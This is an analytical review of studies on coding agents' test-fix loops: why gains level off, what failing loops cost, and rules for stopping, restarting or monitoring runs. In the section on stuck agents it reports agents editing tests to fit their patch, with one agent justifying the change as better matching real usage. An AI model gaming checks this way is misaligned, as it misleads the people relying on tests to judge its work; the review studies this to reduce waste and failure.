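All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks, which correspond to the unfixable fifth in the example. Twelve of these tasks needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file. The best agents found the right file every time, but usually fixed a symptom instead of the cause. In one task, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time it saved and reloaded the figure on certain screens. The correct three-line fix restored the original resolution before saving, but one agent instead changed four files that control the display.

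Sorting, where easier problems are solved first and harder ones remain, also reduces later gains when the attempts themselves cannot get worse. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), small models retried failed programming problems without seeing any earlier attempt, so the eighth retry was made under the same conditions as the first. The gains still approached zero by the seventh retry. About half of the total gain came in the first two retries, compared with about 30% if every failed problem had had the same chance of being solved on each retry.

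### What stuck agents do

Even if sorting explains most of the curve, agents do behave in recognisable ways when they are stuck. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, read the logs of 150 SWE-bench tasks that at least one of three tools had failed to solve. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two were agents, and the third followed a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers identified 342 separate failures, including three habits that prolong a test-fix loop:

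- The agent edits the same code again and again, producing nearly identical patches that differ only in details such as variable names.
- After a failed attempt, it abruptly switches to an unrelated strategy, leaving fragments of incompatible fixes behind.
- It edits the test to suit its patch. One agent justified this by writing that the new test would "better match real Django usage".

The paper groups these habits with other errors in testing and revising, such as misreading test output or forgetting the task. These errors occurred in 49.1% of the tasks that the OpenHands agent failed and 51.7% of those the other agent failed, so each habit alone was less common. For OpenHands, the group's share rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones. Successful runs were mostly short. 80% of OpenHands's successes came within 25 steps, while 80% of its failures came within 54.

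Liu and colleagues then gave OpenHands an adviser, a second copy of the same model that reviewed its plans and interrupted it when it seemed stuck. The pair solved 24 of the 108 tasks that OpenHands had failed alone. OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and no adviser solved only 7. This suggests that the original model was capable of solving many of the tasks. But the adviser's instructions listed the types of failure that the researchers had found in these same tasks, and rerunning the original agent without an adviser would probably have solved some of the tasks too.

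Repetition is also common in more recent failures. In *DUPLEX* (2026), 211 of 223 unsuccessful SWE-bench runs by an agent using Qwen3-Coder showed repetition, such as repeated edits to the same region or repeated local tests. This figure covers only failed runs, and successful agents also edit the same function twice and rerun their tests, so it doesn't show how well repetition predicts failure.

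### Long context or a wrong first diagnosis?

Agents may repeat themselves because their context has become too long to use well, or because they stick with an early mistake. The evidence from 2026 points more towards early mistakes, but most of it comes from models that are no longer the strongest.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs from seven models on Terminal-Bench. The failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, but the error that decided the outcome came at step 7, well before the context could have become very long. The most common cause, in 31% of the runs, was an unchecked assumption. In one case, an agent received the message "sudo: not found", which meant that a program for running commands with administrator rights was missing. The agent assumed that it lacked permission for the task and built everything in the wrong folder.

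In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem after the point from which it never recovered, and in 15% it mainly repeated the same approach. Annotators identified these points in hindsight, and a mistake looks more decisive to someone who knows the run failed. Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

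*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts from the early part of a run whether it will succeed, makes a similar observation about Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. These agents recovered from a fruitless search by opening better files, but rarely gave up a wrong first idea about the cause of the bug. The observation comes from reading runs, not from an experiment.

Verma tested whether models stick to their earlier code when they retry. The models worked on a set of 378 problems and retried each one they failed up to eight times. Some saw nothing of their earlier attempts, some saw their failed program and were told only that it was wrong, and some also saw the test results.

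| Model | No earlier attempt shown | Failed program shown | Failed program and test results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The percentages are the share of problems solved by the end. Including the failed program in the prompt made the two smaller models significantly less successful, and adding the test results did not measurably help. With the failed program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries produced a nearly identical program, compared with 2% to 14% without it. Prompt length alone doesn't explain this, because adding solutions to other problems made no significant difference.

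The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts got better, from 13.8 percentage points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest, where it was no longer significant. It may have disappeared for a frontier model writing short functions. But if the penalty depends on how bad the first attempt is, it could still affect a strong model that misdiagnoses a difficult bug.

Long context seems to play some part. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) studies agents that find the right code to change but fail to fix it properly. Among 914 such failures, the edits became incoherent in 64% of the longest quarter of runs and 22% of the shortest quarter. Harder tasks also produce longer runs, so task difficulty may explain some of this difference. Failures in which the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it made up 10% to 11% of the total in both short and long runs, showing no connection with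 length.

Shortening an agent's context can make its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested agents on business decisions and not on code, each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% when the agent kept its full history and by 50% when the history was shortened. The paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps, not the length of the text. Success can also decline over a longer task even if the agent gets no worse at each step. As *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out, an agent that completes any one repair 80% of the time will complete four independent repairs only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

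Agents also spoil their own work less often than one might assume from comparing short and long runs. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) examined 43 tasks that an agent had solved with a limit of 50 steps but failed with a limit of 100. The logs showed that the agent had written a correct patch and then damaged it in only two of them. The most common explanation, which accounted for 18 tasks, was that the two runs had explored different paths.

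### Do frontier models keep improving for longer?

If newer models are better at abandoning a failed approach, they should benefit from more attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could submit up to 999 times per run, within 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. In one condition they learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement.

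On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting raised the share of solved tasks by 14.4 percentage points on average, and 90% of this gain came within three submissions with feedback or four without. On Terminal-Bench the gain was 10.4 points, and 90% of it took five submissions with feedback or fourteen without. So on SWE-Bench Pro, these much stronger models also made most of their gains early, at about the same point as the cheap models in *Is Three the Magic Number?*. An agent may run its own tests many times before submitting, though, so a submission isn't the same as a round. The harness also ended a run after three equivalent submissions in a row, which may have cut off some late successes.

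On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual maximum token budget added only 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving slowly when they reached the limit. *RoadmapBench* (2026), which asks agents to upgrade software from one version to the next, found that most models gained little after 200 steps. The best ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, solved only 30% to 39% of the tasks, so most of the work was still unsolved when they levelled off.

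McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did not consistently plateau later on the two coding benchmarks. The difference was clearest in mathematics, where the two oldest models plateaued first. On coding, newer models mainly improved by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Several newer generations have appeared since, so the plateau may have moved.

A better model's gains don't necessarily level off later. If an agent's chance of fixing an ordinary failure rises from 50% to 80% per round, it makes most of its gains sooner. But if it starts to occasionally fix failures it could never fix before, its gains continue for longer. In the example with 1,600 failures, suppose half of the 320 unfixable ones become fixable with a 5% chance per round. The chance of fixing a remaining failure in round ten is then 2.4% instead of 0.4%, and it takes about 14 rounds to fix half of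 the newly fixable failures.

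## What does a loop that fails cost?

The late rounds of a test-fix loop fix the fewest failures, and they usually cost the most because the harness resends the growing conversation with every call. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calls the result a "pricey context snowball". The growth in one loop's cost is fairly easy to calculate, but the share of an agent's total bill that comes from failed loops is much harder to estimate.

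### Why late rounds cost more

Suppose, for simplicity, that each round takes one model call. Every call sends *b* tokens of fixed material, such as the instructions and the task, plus *c* tokens for each earlier round's edit and test output. Round *t* then sends *b* + *c*(*t* − 1) tokens, and *T* rounds together send

*Tb* + *cT*(*T* − 1)/2

With *b* = 20,000 and *c* = 5,000, the first round sends 20,000 tokens, the tenth sends 65,000 and the fortieth sends 215,000. Ten rounds use 425,000 input tokens in total and forty use 4.7 million, so four times as many rounds use eleven times as many tokens. From the tenth round on, the repeated history makes up more than half of the total, and the growth approaches quadratic. *Tokalator* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring context use, gives the same growth rate for any conversation that resends its full history.

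Most real rounds take several calls, which makes them more expensive. If each round has five calls that add 1,000 tokens each, forty rounds use 23.9 million tokens, even though the final conversation is about as long as before. An agent can therefore save many tokens by reading five files in one call rather than in five separate calls.

Each fix takes more tokens in later rounds because calls get longer and succeed less often. In the earlier example with 1,600 failures, round one fixed 40% of the remaining failures and round six fixed about 6%. Round one used 20,000 input tokens per call, or 50,000 for each failure it fixed. Round six used 45,000 per call, or 810,000 for each failure it fixed, which is 16 times as many.

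### What caching and compression change

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed version of text already sent to the model and charges less when the same text is sent again. *Beyond Accuracy* lists the November 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as $3 per million tokens for ordinary input, $3.75 for cache writes, $0.30 for cache reads and $15 for output. At those prices, the input for forty rounds of the example costs $14.10 without caching and $2.15 with it. The input for ten rounds costs $1.28 without caching and $0.35 with it, so even with caching, forty rounds cost about six times as much as ten.

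The savings in real runs are similar. When Claude Code repaired a bug successfully in that study, it read an average of 3.62 million tokens from the cache, wrote 141,000 to it and sent only 799 at the ordinary price. The average repair cost $1.88 and would have cost about $11.50 without caching. Reading old context made up more than half of the bill, even at a tenth of the ordinary price.

Cached text expires. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its calculations on a rate at which text stays cached for five minutes. If the tests take longer than that to run, the next call may have to write the whole conversation to the cache again. In round forty of the example, the input would then cost 81 cents instead of about 8.

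Compression shortens the conversation itself. Suppose the harness replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary after every ten rounds. Forty rounds then use about 2.1 million input tokens, including the calls that write the summaries, instead of 4.7 million. The total now grows in proportion to the number of rounds because the length of each call is capped.

But a summary may lose details of earlier failed repairs. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that a tool response that leaves out too much can lead to extra calls and slow the task down. A new summary must also be written to the cache at the full write price.

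It is safer to keep unnecessary text out of the conversation in the first place. Bai and colleagues traced the cost of one run call by call. They found that the cost of rereading old context rose steadily, while new material such as opened files and test output caused sudden jumps. If a 10,000-token test log enters the conversation in round five of forty, the agent sends it to the model another 35 times, adding 350,000 tokens.

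### Does spending more on the same task help?

Bai and colleagues ran the OpenHands agent with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. For a given model and task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others.

The researchers then ranked the four runs on each task by cost. Success rates rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens alone, success rates fell again in the runs with the most tokens. This comparison is more informative than most because it holds the task and model constant. It suggests that when a run costs more than usual, the extra spending rarely helps much, but not that most of these runs fail.

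Agents in the more expensive runs also returned to the same files to view and edit them much more often, which Bai and colleagues interpret as inefficient searching. Some of this repetition probably was inefficient, but about half of the file actions by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2 were repeats even on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved.

All eight models failed another 100 tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on these than on the 230 solved tasks, whereas Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise when a task is too hard for them, so they keep exploring and retrying. All the models had the same tasks, so the tasks can't explain the difference between them. However, Kimi-K2 also used far more tokens than GPT-5 on the tasks it solved, so part of its larger increase may reflect generally wasteful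 token use.

Users can't easily avoid expensive runs by asking for an estimate first. When the researchers had each agent inspect the project and predict its own token use, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Every model tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task.

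### Failed and successful repairs

*Beyond Accuracy* compares the cost of failed and successful repairs more directly. Four agents each attempted 404 multi-hunk bugs (ones that need edits in several places), mostly in Java projects. The last column, calculated from the study's averages, shows the share of each agent's total spending that went to bugs it failed to fix.

| Agent | Bugs not fixed | Successful repair | Failed repair | Ratio | Spent on failures |
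|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7% | $1.88 | $3.69 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Codex | 13% | $0.17 | $0.30 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Qwen Code | 73% | $0.49 | $0.62 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Gemini CLI | 57% | $0.37 | $2.02 | 5.4 | 88% |

Depending on the agent, failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones and took 1.3 to 4.3 times as long. Codex, for example, spent an average of 22 minutes on a failed repair and 5 minutes on a successful one.

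How often an agent fails matters as much as how much a failure costs relative to a success. Each Claude Code failure cost twice as much as a success, but failures were so rare that they took up only an eighth of its spending. Each Qwen Code failure cost only slightly more than a success, yet failures took up more than three quarters of its spending.

The dollar amounts are a poor basis for comparing the agents. Claude Code's costs include the discount for cached text, while the other three agents' costs are estimated at full price for all input. Codex kept no record of its token use, so the researchers reconstructed it from the prompts and replies. They estimated 92,000 input tokens per successful repair, compared with nearly 3.8 million for Claude Code. The reconstruction may have missed much of the history that Codex resent with each call. If so, Codex's failures probably also cost more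 relative to its successes than the table shows, because longer runs resend more history.

### Hard tasks cost more even without a loop

A failed attempt can be expensive because the task is hard, even if the agent never loops. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Each easy task costs $1 and each hard one costs $3, whether the agent succeeds or fails. If it succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, its failures cost $2.75 on average and its successes cost $1.50, because most of the failures are on hard tasks.

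| | Easy tasks ($1 each) | Hard tasks ($3 each) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 90 | 30 | $1.50 |
| Failures | 10 | 70 | $2.75 |

The average failure costs 1.8 times as much as the average success, although the agent never wasted extra money on a failing run. This ratio is close to those for Codex and Claude Code in the multi-hunk study. The hard tasks would have to cost at least 5.4 times as much as the easy ones to produce Gemini CLI's ratio of 5.4 in the same way. That is possible, but difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation for Gemini CLI's ratio.

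The bugs that agents failed to fix in that study were harder than the ones they fixed. The researchers scored each bug by how much the required edits differed from one another and how far apart they were in the code. The score averaged 0.62 for the bugs Claude Code failed to fix and 0.44 for those it fixed. The other agents' failures also scored higher than their successes.

A simple correction for difficulty would not solve the problem, because people's difficulty ratings only loosely predict how many tokens an agent uses. Bai and colleagues compared token use with developers' estimates of how long each SWE-bench task would take a person, and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

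Comparing runs on the same task is better, and it weakens the evidence that failures are expensive. In the four-run comparison, success rates mostly levelled off as costs rose. Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison of run lengths within tasks also weakens that evidence.

### Waste that shows up in the logs

A researcher can look for individual actions that achieved nothing, instead of comparing whole runs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* for 1,200 runs on 300 SWE-bench tasks. They studied Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much simpler harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, with three models. Their software searched the logs for three behaviours and estimated what share of each task's cost they caused.

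| Behaviour | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading code the agent had already retrieved | 5.01% | 8.42% | 7.88% | 11.41% |
| Writing a script nearly identical to an earlier one | 1.02% | 9.57% | 8.85% | 7.91% |
| Rerunning tests without changing the code | 0.83% | 3.17% | 5.39% | 3.43% |
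| All three | 6.86% | 21.16% | 22.12% | 22.75% |

With the same model, Claude Code wasted about a third as much as Mini-SWE-Agent, so the harness matters a lot. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this difference to Claude Code's tools, which return line numbers and show whether an edit worked. Mini-SWE-Agent edits files through shell commands that can fail silently, and the agent then has to reread the file.

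Rerunning tests without changing the code was usually the cheapest of the three. Hu and colleagues identify three causes, and give an example of each:

- The agent didn't know how to run the project's tests. On a task in the web framework Django, Claude Code tried the wrong command eight times before it found the project's own test runner.
- The agent couldn't find the information it needed in the output. On a task in the mathematics library SymPy, MiniMax-M3 ran one test eight times with different filters. The failures turned out to come from the installed version of Python.
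- The agent couldn't decide what to do. On another Django task, Sonnet 4.6 had written a fix by step 66, and only one test still failed, because it checked for the behaviour that the task was supposed to remove. The agent recognised that it could update the test, but wasn't sure whether its instructions allowed this. It reran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times, changed nothing, and failed when it ran out of steps.

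The Django stall began with an outdated test, but the agent wasted work because it didn't settle the question, even though it had all the evidence it needed after the first run.

These percentages leave out most of what happens in a test-fix loop. The detector resets whenever the agent changes the program, so it doesn't count the first test run after an edit. An agent that made forty useless edits and ran the tests once after each would score zero for test reruns. The detector also counts some sensible reruns as waste, such as running a test twice to check whether it is flaky. The 5.39% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of failed test-fix rounds.

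### What written guidance saved

Hu and colleagues then tried three remedies on 200 other SWE-bench tasks and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. They tested each remedy with four combinations of agent and model on both benchmarks, for a total of eight settings per remedy.

The first remedy, CodeGraph, lets agents look up functions and the connections between them. It was supposed to reduce rereading, and did so by more than 75% in Claude Code. But it raised costs by 8% to 28% in four of the eight settings and did not clearly lower them in any. Its answers were long, and many agents used it in addition to their ordinary searches. In Claude Code, it also shifted work from a cheaper helper model to the more expensive main one.

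The researchers also had models study their own earlier runs and write rules for avoiding waste. The resulting 23 to 41 rules per agent lowered costs by 9% to 22% in three settings. Once the researchers spread the cost of writing the rules over the 300 test tasks, only one clear saving remained, of about 10%. Over thousands of tasks, that cost would be negligible per task.

Seven rules written by the researchers worked best. They lowered costs by 7.88% to 41.73% in six of the eight settings, with little effect on the number of tasks solved. The only clear loss was 1.5 percentage points for Claude Code on the SWE-bench tasks. Several of the rules apply directly to a test-fix loop:

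- Find out how the project runs its tests, and don't mistake a configuration error for a fault in the code.
- Save the full test output to a file and search the file instead of running the tests again.
- Rerun tests only after the code has changed.
- When repeated reads, tests or edits produce no new evidence, stop, write down what is still uncertain and try something materially different.
- If only the verification is stuck, submit the best current solution.

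The largest saving, 41.73%, was about twice the share of costs that the three behaviours had caused for the same agent and model in the first part of the study. One reason is that avoiding an action also shortens all later calls and may prevent further actions, such as reasoning about the output of a pointless test. The rules also discouraged some expensive habits that the detector did not measure, such as rewriting a whole file to change a few lines. The researchers tested all seven rules together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

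The savings were smaller for Claude Code. It saved 14% on SWE-bench, and any difference on SWE-Bench Pro was indistinguishable from chance. Its built-in instructions already discourage some of the same behaviour. On SWE-Bench Pro, it reran tests 46% more often with the rules, although these counts vary a lot from run to run.

Microsoft Research's TokenEconomizer takes a more automatic approach. Potts (2026), in *Helping AI coding agents work smarter, for less*, describes it as an open-source plugin that uses lessons from past sessions to reduce costs. It monitors the agent from outside and adjusts its prompts and tool settings without changing the model or the harness. Potts reports that it lowered the average cost per SWE-bench task by 18.4% to 30.9% in five combinations of agent and model, after counting the cost of the plugin itself. Four of the five also solved more tasks. The baseline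 agents ran at a high-effort setting, so users who already choose a lower one might save less.

TokenEconomizer lowered costs in every project tested, while the other strategies in the comparison lowered costs in some projects and raised them in others. TokenEconomizer's savings are averages over all tasks, so they don't show how much came from interrupting failing loops and how much from making ordinary work more efficient.

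### How much do repeated test-fix rounds cost?

None of these studies measured the share of spending that went to repeated, unsuccessful test-fix rounds. To do so, a researcher would have to identify the rounds in each run, decide which made no progress, and add up their costs.

Some estimates measure how much of agents' work goes to fixing and checking in general. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues divided into phases, fixing accounted for 34% of model calls and validation for 17%. Shihab and colleagues found in *Tokenomics* (2026) that repeated code review used an average of 59.4% of the tokens when ChatDev, a system of several cooperating agents, worked on 30 tasks. But much of this work was useful, and successful repairs also require editing and testing.

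The multi-hunk study allows a rough estimate of how much agents spent on editing, building and testing in failed runs alone. Failed repairs took 13% of Claude Code's total spending, and 44% of the commands in those repairs edited, built or tested the program. If every command cost the same, those commands took about 6% of its total spending. The same calculation gives 13% for Codex, 32% for Qwen Code and 63% for Gemini CLI.

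These figures probably overstate the cost of repeated rounds, since they include each run's first reasonable attempts. They could understate it in runs where most of the editing and testing came late, when each call costs more. The mix of commands suggests that the failed runs had different problems. Claude Code searched more and edited less when it failed. Codex spent 10% of its commands on builds in failed repairs and 6% in successful ones, which looks more like repeated attempts to get a fix working. Testing was about the same share of commands in failed and successful repairs for every agent except Gemini CLI, where it fell from 23% to 18%.

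Gemini CLI's 63% is the least reliable of the four as an estimate of test-fix rounds, because much of that money went on repeated edits with no test run between them. Edits made up 43% of its commands in failed repairs, compared with 26% in successful ones, and it made three edits in a row more than twice as often when it failed.

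## When should a loop be stopped, restarted or handed to a person?

Late rounds cost more and fix less, so a failing run usually reaches a point where another round isn't worth running. The harness has to detect that point from information available during the run, and can then stop the run, restart it or hand it to a person.

### When another round is worth its price

The basic rule is to run another round as long as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the round succeeds, *V* is the value of a fix and *c* is the cost of the round.

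The table uses the success chances from the earlier example with 1,600 failures. These chances fall with each round because the easy failures get fixed first. The table assumes that a fix is worth $8 and a round costs $1, and its dollar amounts are calculated from the unrounded chances.

| Round | Success chance | Expected value of the round | Average profit per failure if the loop stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
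| 1 | 0.40 | $3.20 | $2.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | $2.67 | $3.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | $2.00 | $3.60 |
| 4 | 0.17 | $1.33 | $3.70 |
| 5 | 0.10 | $0.80 | $3.65 |

The fourth round returns $1.33 for $1, but the fifth returns 80 cents, so the loop should stop after the fourth. Stopping one round early loses only 10 cents per failure on average, and stopping one round late loses 5 cents. Letting every unsuccessful run continue for twenty rounds would reduce the profit to about 80 cents.

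The value of a fix, *V*, depends on what would happen without it. If a developer would otherwise repair the failure in ten minutes, *V* is roughly the cost of ten minutes of the developer's time, however important the software is.

Looking only one round ahead is optimal if success chances never rise and costs never fall, because once one round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be either. The rule fails when a round mainly prepares for the next one. Suppose an agent spends a $1 round adding log messages, which cannot fix the bug but raises the next round's chance of success to 0.6. The one-step rule would stop the loop immediately, because the first round has no chance of success. But the two rounds together cost $2 and have an expected return of 0.6 × $8 = $4.80. To account for this, a harness has to evaluate the two rounds together.

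### When the check can be wrong

The basic rule assumes that the program is still incorrect. If the check is unreliable, the program may already be correct, and another round could break it. As shown earlier, a further round does harm on average once the probability that the program is correct exceeds α/(α + β), where α is the repair rate and β the damage rate. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a method called VRR-Stop that estimates this probability during the run:

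1. Before deployment, the developers estimate the repair and damage rates from up to 300 labelled examples. They also estimate how often the verifier accepts incorrect answers and rejects correct ones.
2. The loop starts with a belief equal to the share of first drafts that are correct.
3. The verifier, usually a language model, judges the current version eight times. Bayes' rule turns the number of acceptances into an updated belief.
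4. If the belief has reached α/(α + β), the loop stops and keeps the current version.
5. Otherwise the agent makes one repair. The method adjusts the belief for the chances of repair and damage, and returns to step 3. It allows at most five repairs.

If the verifier accepts incorrect versions with probability ρ₀ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ₁, then *S* acceptances in *M* judgments change the odds that the version is correct as follows:

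odds after = odds before × ((1 − ρ₁)/ρ₀)^*S* × (ρ₁/(1 − ρ₀))^(*M* − *S*)

In one experiment, repairs rarely did damage (β = 0.02), and the stopping point was a belief of 0.95. With the rates measured there and a starting belief of 0.74, six acceptances out of eight raise the belief to 0.92, so the agent makes another repair. Seven raise it to 0.99, and the loop stops. In another experiment, repairs were very destructive (β = 0.79), and the stopping point was only 0.29. Five acceptances gave a belief of 0.75, which was more than enough to stop.

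The tested version leaves out the cost of a round. If each repair must raise the probability that the program is correct by at least *c*/*V*, the stopping point falls to (α − *c*/*V*)/(α + β). When the program is certainly incorrect, this requirement is the same as the basic rule, with α as the chance of success.

The headline gain of 60.6 percentage points over five fixed repair rounds comes from a stress test on school mathematics problems, not from repairing software projects. The researchers changed numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of each problem but gave the verifier the original. In one case, the correct answer, $75, received only four of eight votes. The repairer, whose copy said "17 minutes" instead of "10 minutes", changed the answer to $40, and the verifier accepted it with six votes.

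| Policy | Correct answers, altered problems | Correct answers, unaltered problems |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Five fixed rounds | 11.6% | 87.5% |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 84.5% |

On the altered problems, almost all the gain came from avoiding harmful repairs. VRR-Stop scored 2.2 points higher than making no repairs, a difference that could be due to chance. On the unaltered problems, running a fixed five rounds did best. Across eight settings, the one-step rule with the true rates was at most 4 points worse than the best fixed number of rounds chosen in hindsight, so not looking further ahead did little harm.

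VRR-Stop depends on a verifier that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One model accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of incorrect ones, so its votes barely distinguished the two. VRR-Stop estimated the error rates wrongly and kept repairing, which left only 22.3% of final answers correct, compared with 80.3% without repair. A simpler fallback, which replaced the current version only if the new one received at least five more votes, kept accuracy at 79.3%.

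In a test-fix loop, running the same test eight times does not give eight independent pieces of evidence. If the test is wrong, it will usually reject a correct program every time, and the calculation would treat those rejections as overwhelming evidence that the program is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Stop on 150 short Python problems, where it matched a version that knew the true error rates, but they did not test it on whole projects.

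### Work that continues after a pass

Coding agents often keep working after a check has passed. *JevCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used a cheap judge model called Jev to find the first point in a run at which a previously failing check passed. Jev found such a point in 130 of 400 runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 57 of 400 with Qwen3.8-27B and 156 of 400 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. After that point, the models made a median of 9, 5 and 14 further requests, respectively.

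Only 16 of the 149 Gemini runs with a usable record edited the source code after the tests passed. The pass did not prove that the fix was correct, though, since 43 of the 156 Gemini runs ended with a patch that failed the official tests.

The researchers then had the harness submit the current patch as soon as Jev recognised such a pass. On 72 SWE-bench tasks, half of which DeepSeek had failed before, this policy resolved 45 issues, compared with 39 without it. The difference could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +18.1 percentage points. Two other interventions, reminders to submit and hints about what kind of action to take next, resolved 44 and 45 issues. All three were compared with the same unguided runs, which were separate attempts at the tasks, so an unlucky set of unguided runs could explain part of each gain.

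In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs and tested the intermediate patches to compare stopping with continuing in the same run. In their main test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, these commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs that reached a pass.

Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% of the total cost, but the share of tasks solved fell by up to 3.9 points. A more cautious rule stopped the loop only after the same patch had passed twice. In 386 new runs, this rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 point, although the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. About 30% of the patches at which such rules stopped the loop still failed held-out tests.

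How much an early stop loses depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues calculate the loss as

*r* × *u* × δ

where *r* is the share of runs the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the patch would have changed later, and δ is the average net number of successes per changed patch. With the same model, the harness SWE-agent lost 2.8 points and mini-SWE-agent only 0.3, mainly because *u* was 40% in the first and 10% in the second. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early slightly improved the results.

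Qwen3.6-27B was a poor judge of when to stop. When asked at its first pass whether to submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. Its patch was already correct in most of the cases where it continued.

### Giving up before a pass

Ending a run before it passes is riskier, because the harness has to predict what would happen if the run continued. The harness can recognise a stall fairly well from the log. Jev identified 99.4% of reworded repetitions of an earlier command and wrongly flagged 0.6% of other commands. It was much worse at predicting whether a patch would pass the official tests.

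Zhang and colleagues used this ability to end stalled Qwen runs. Before each command, Jev estimated whether the command would add information or progress. Two low estimates in a row triggered a reminder, and four made the harness submit the current patch. On 72 tasks from a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, this saved an average of 1.258 million tokens per task. Qwen had previously failed two thirds of these tasks, so the saving would be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

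The guided and unguided agents each resolved 27 issues, including six that the other did not. Unguided repair resolved four of the 34 tasks on which the harness ended the run early. The complete JevCoder workflow, which also recommends code to read and next steps, shows the same pattern on 400 tasks per model.

| Repair model | Change in tokens | Newly resolved | No longer resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
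| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −21.6% | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −50.6% | 49 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −26.9% | 25 | 14 |

Some of these changes would occur between any two sets of runs. The token savings also overstate the money saved with DeepSeek, whose estimated API cost fell by only 4.2% once Jev's charges were included.

A fixed cap on repair rounds stops a loop without anyone having to judge the agent's progress. Repair tools commonly allow three or five rounds, and *SAFEdit* (2026), a system for editing code on instruction, justifies its cap of three by citing earlier evidence of diminishing returns. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stopping rule based only on the number of steps, using runs of Qwen3.6-27B. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the rule stopped 20% of the failing runs and saved 11% of the tokens. At the same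 target, a small trained monitor that also read the agent's recent actions stopped 31% of the failing runs and saved 20% of the tokens.

Monitoring has its own cost. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, show that it lowers the cost per solved task only if

*g* > *m* + *r*

Here *g* is the share of execution cost saved, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original execution cost, and *r* is the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. In one test, Claude Opus 5 best predicted which runs would fail, but its checks cost 45% as much as the runs and saved only 16% of the execution cost, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

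StopLoss is a monitor that uses a small model to read an agent's last three actions and their results. On SWE-bench runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped 1.0% of the successful runs and 5.0% of the failing ones, and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it lowered that cost by 24% but stopped 27.8% of the successful runs.

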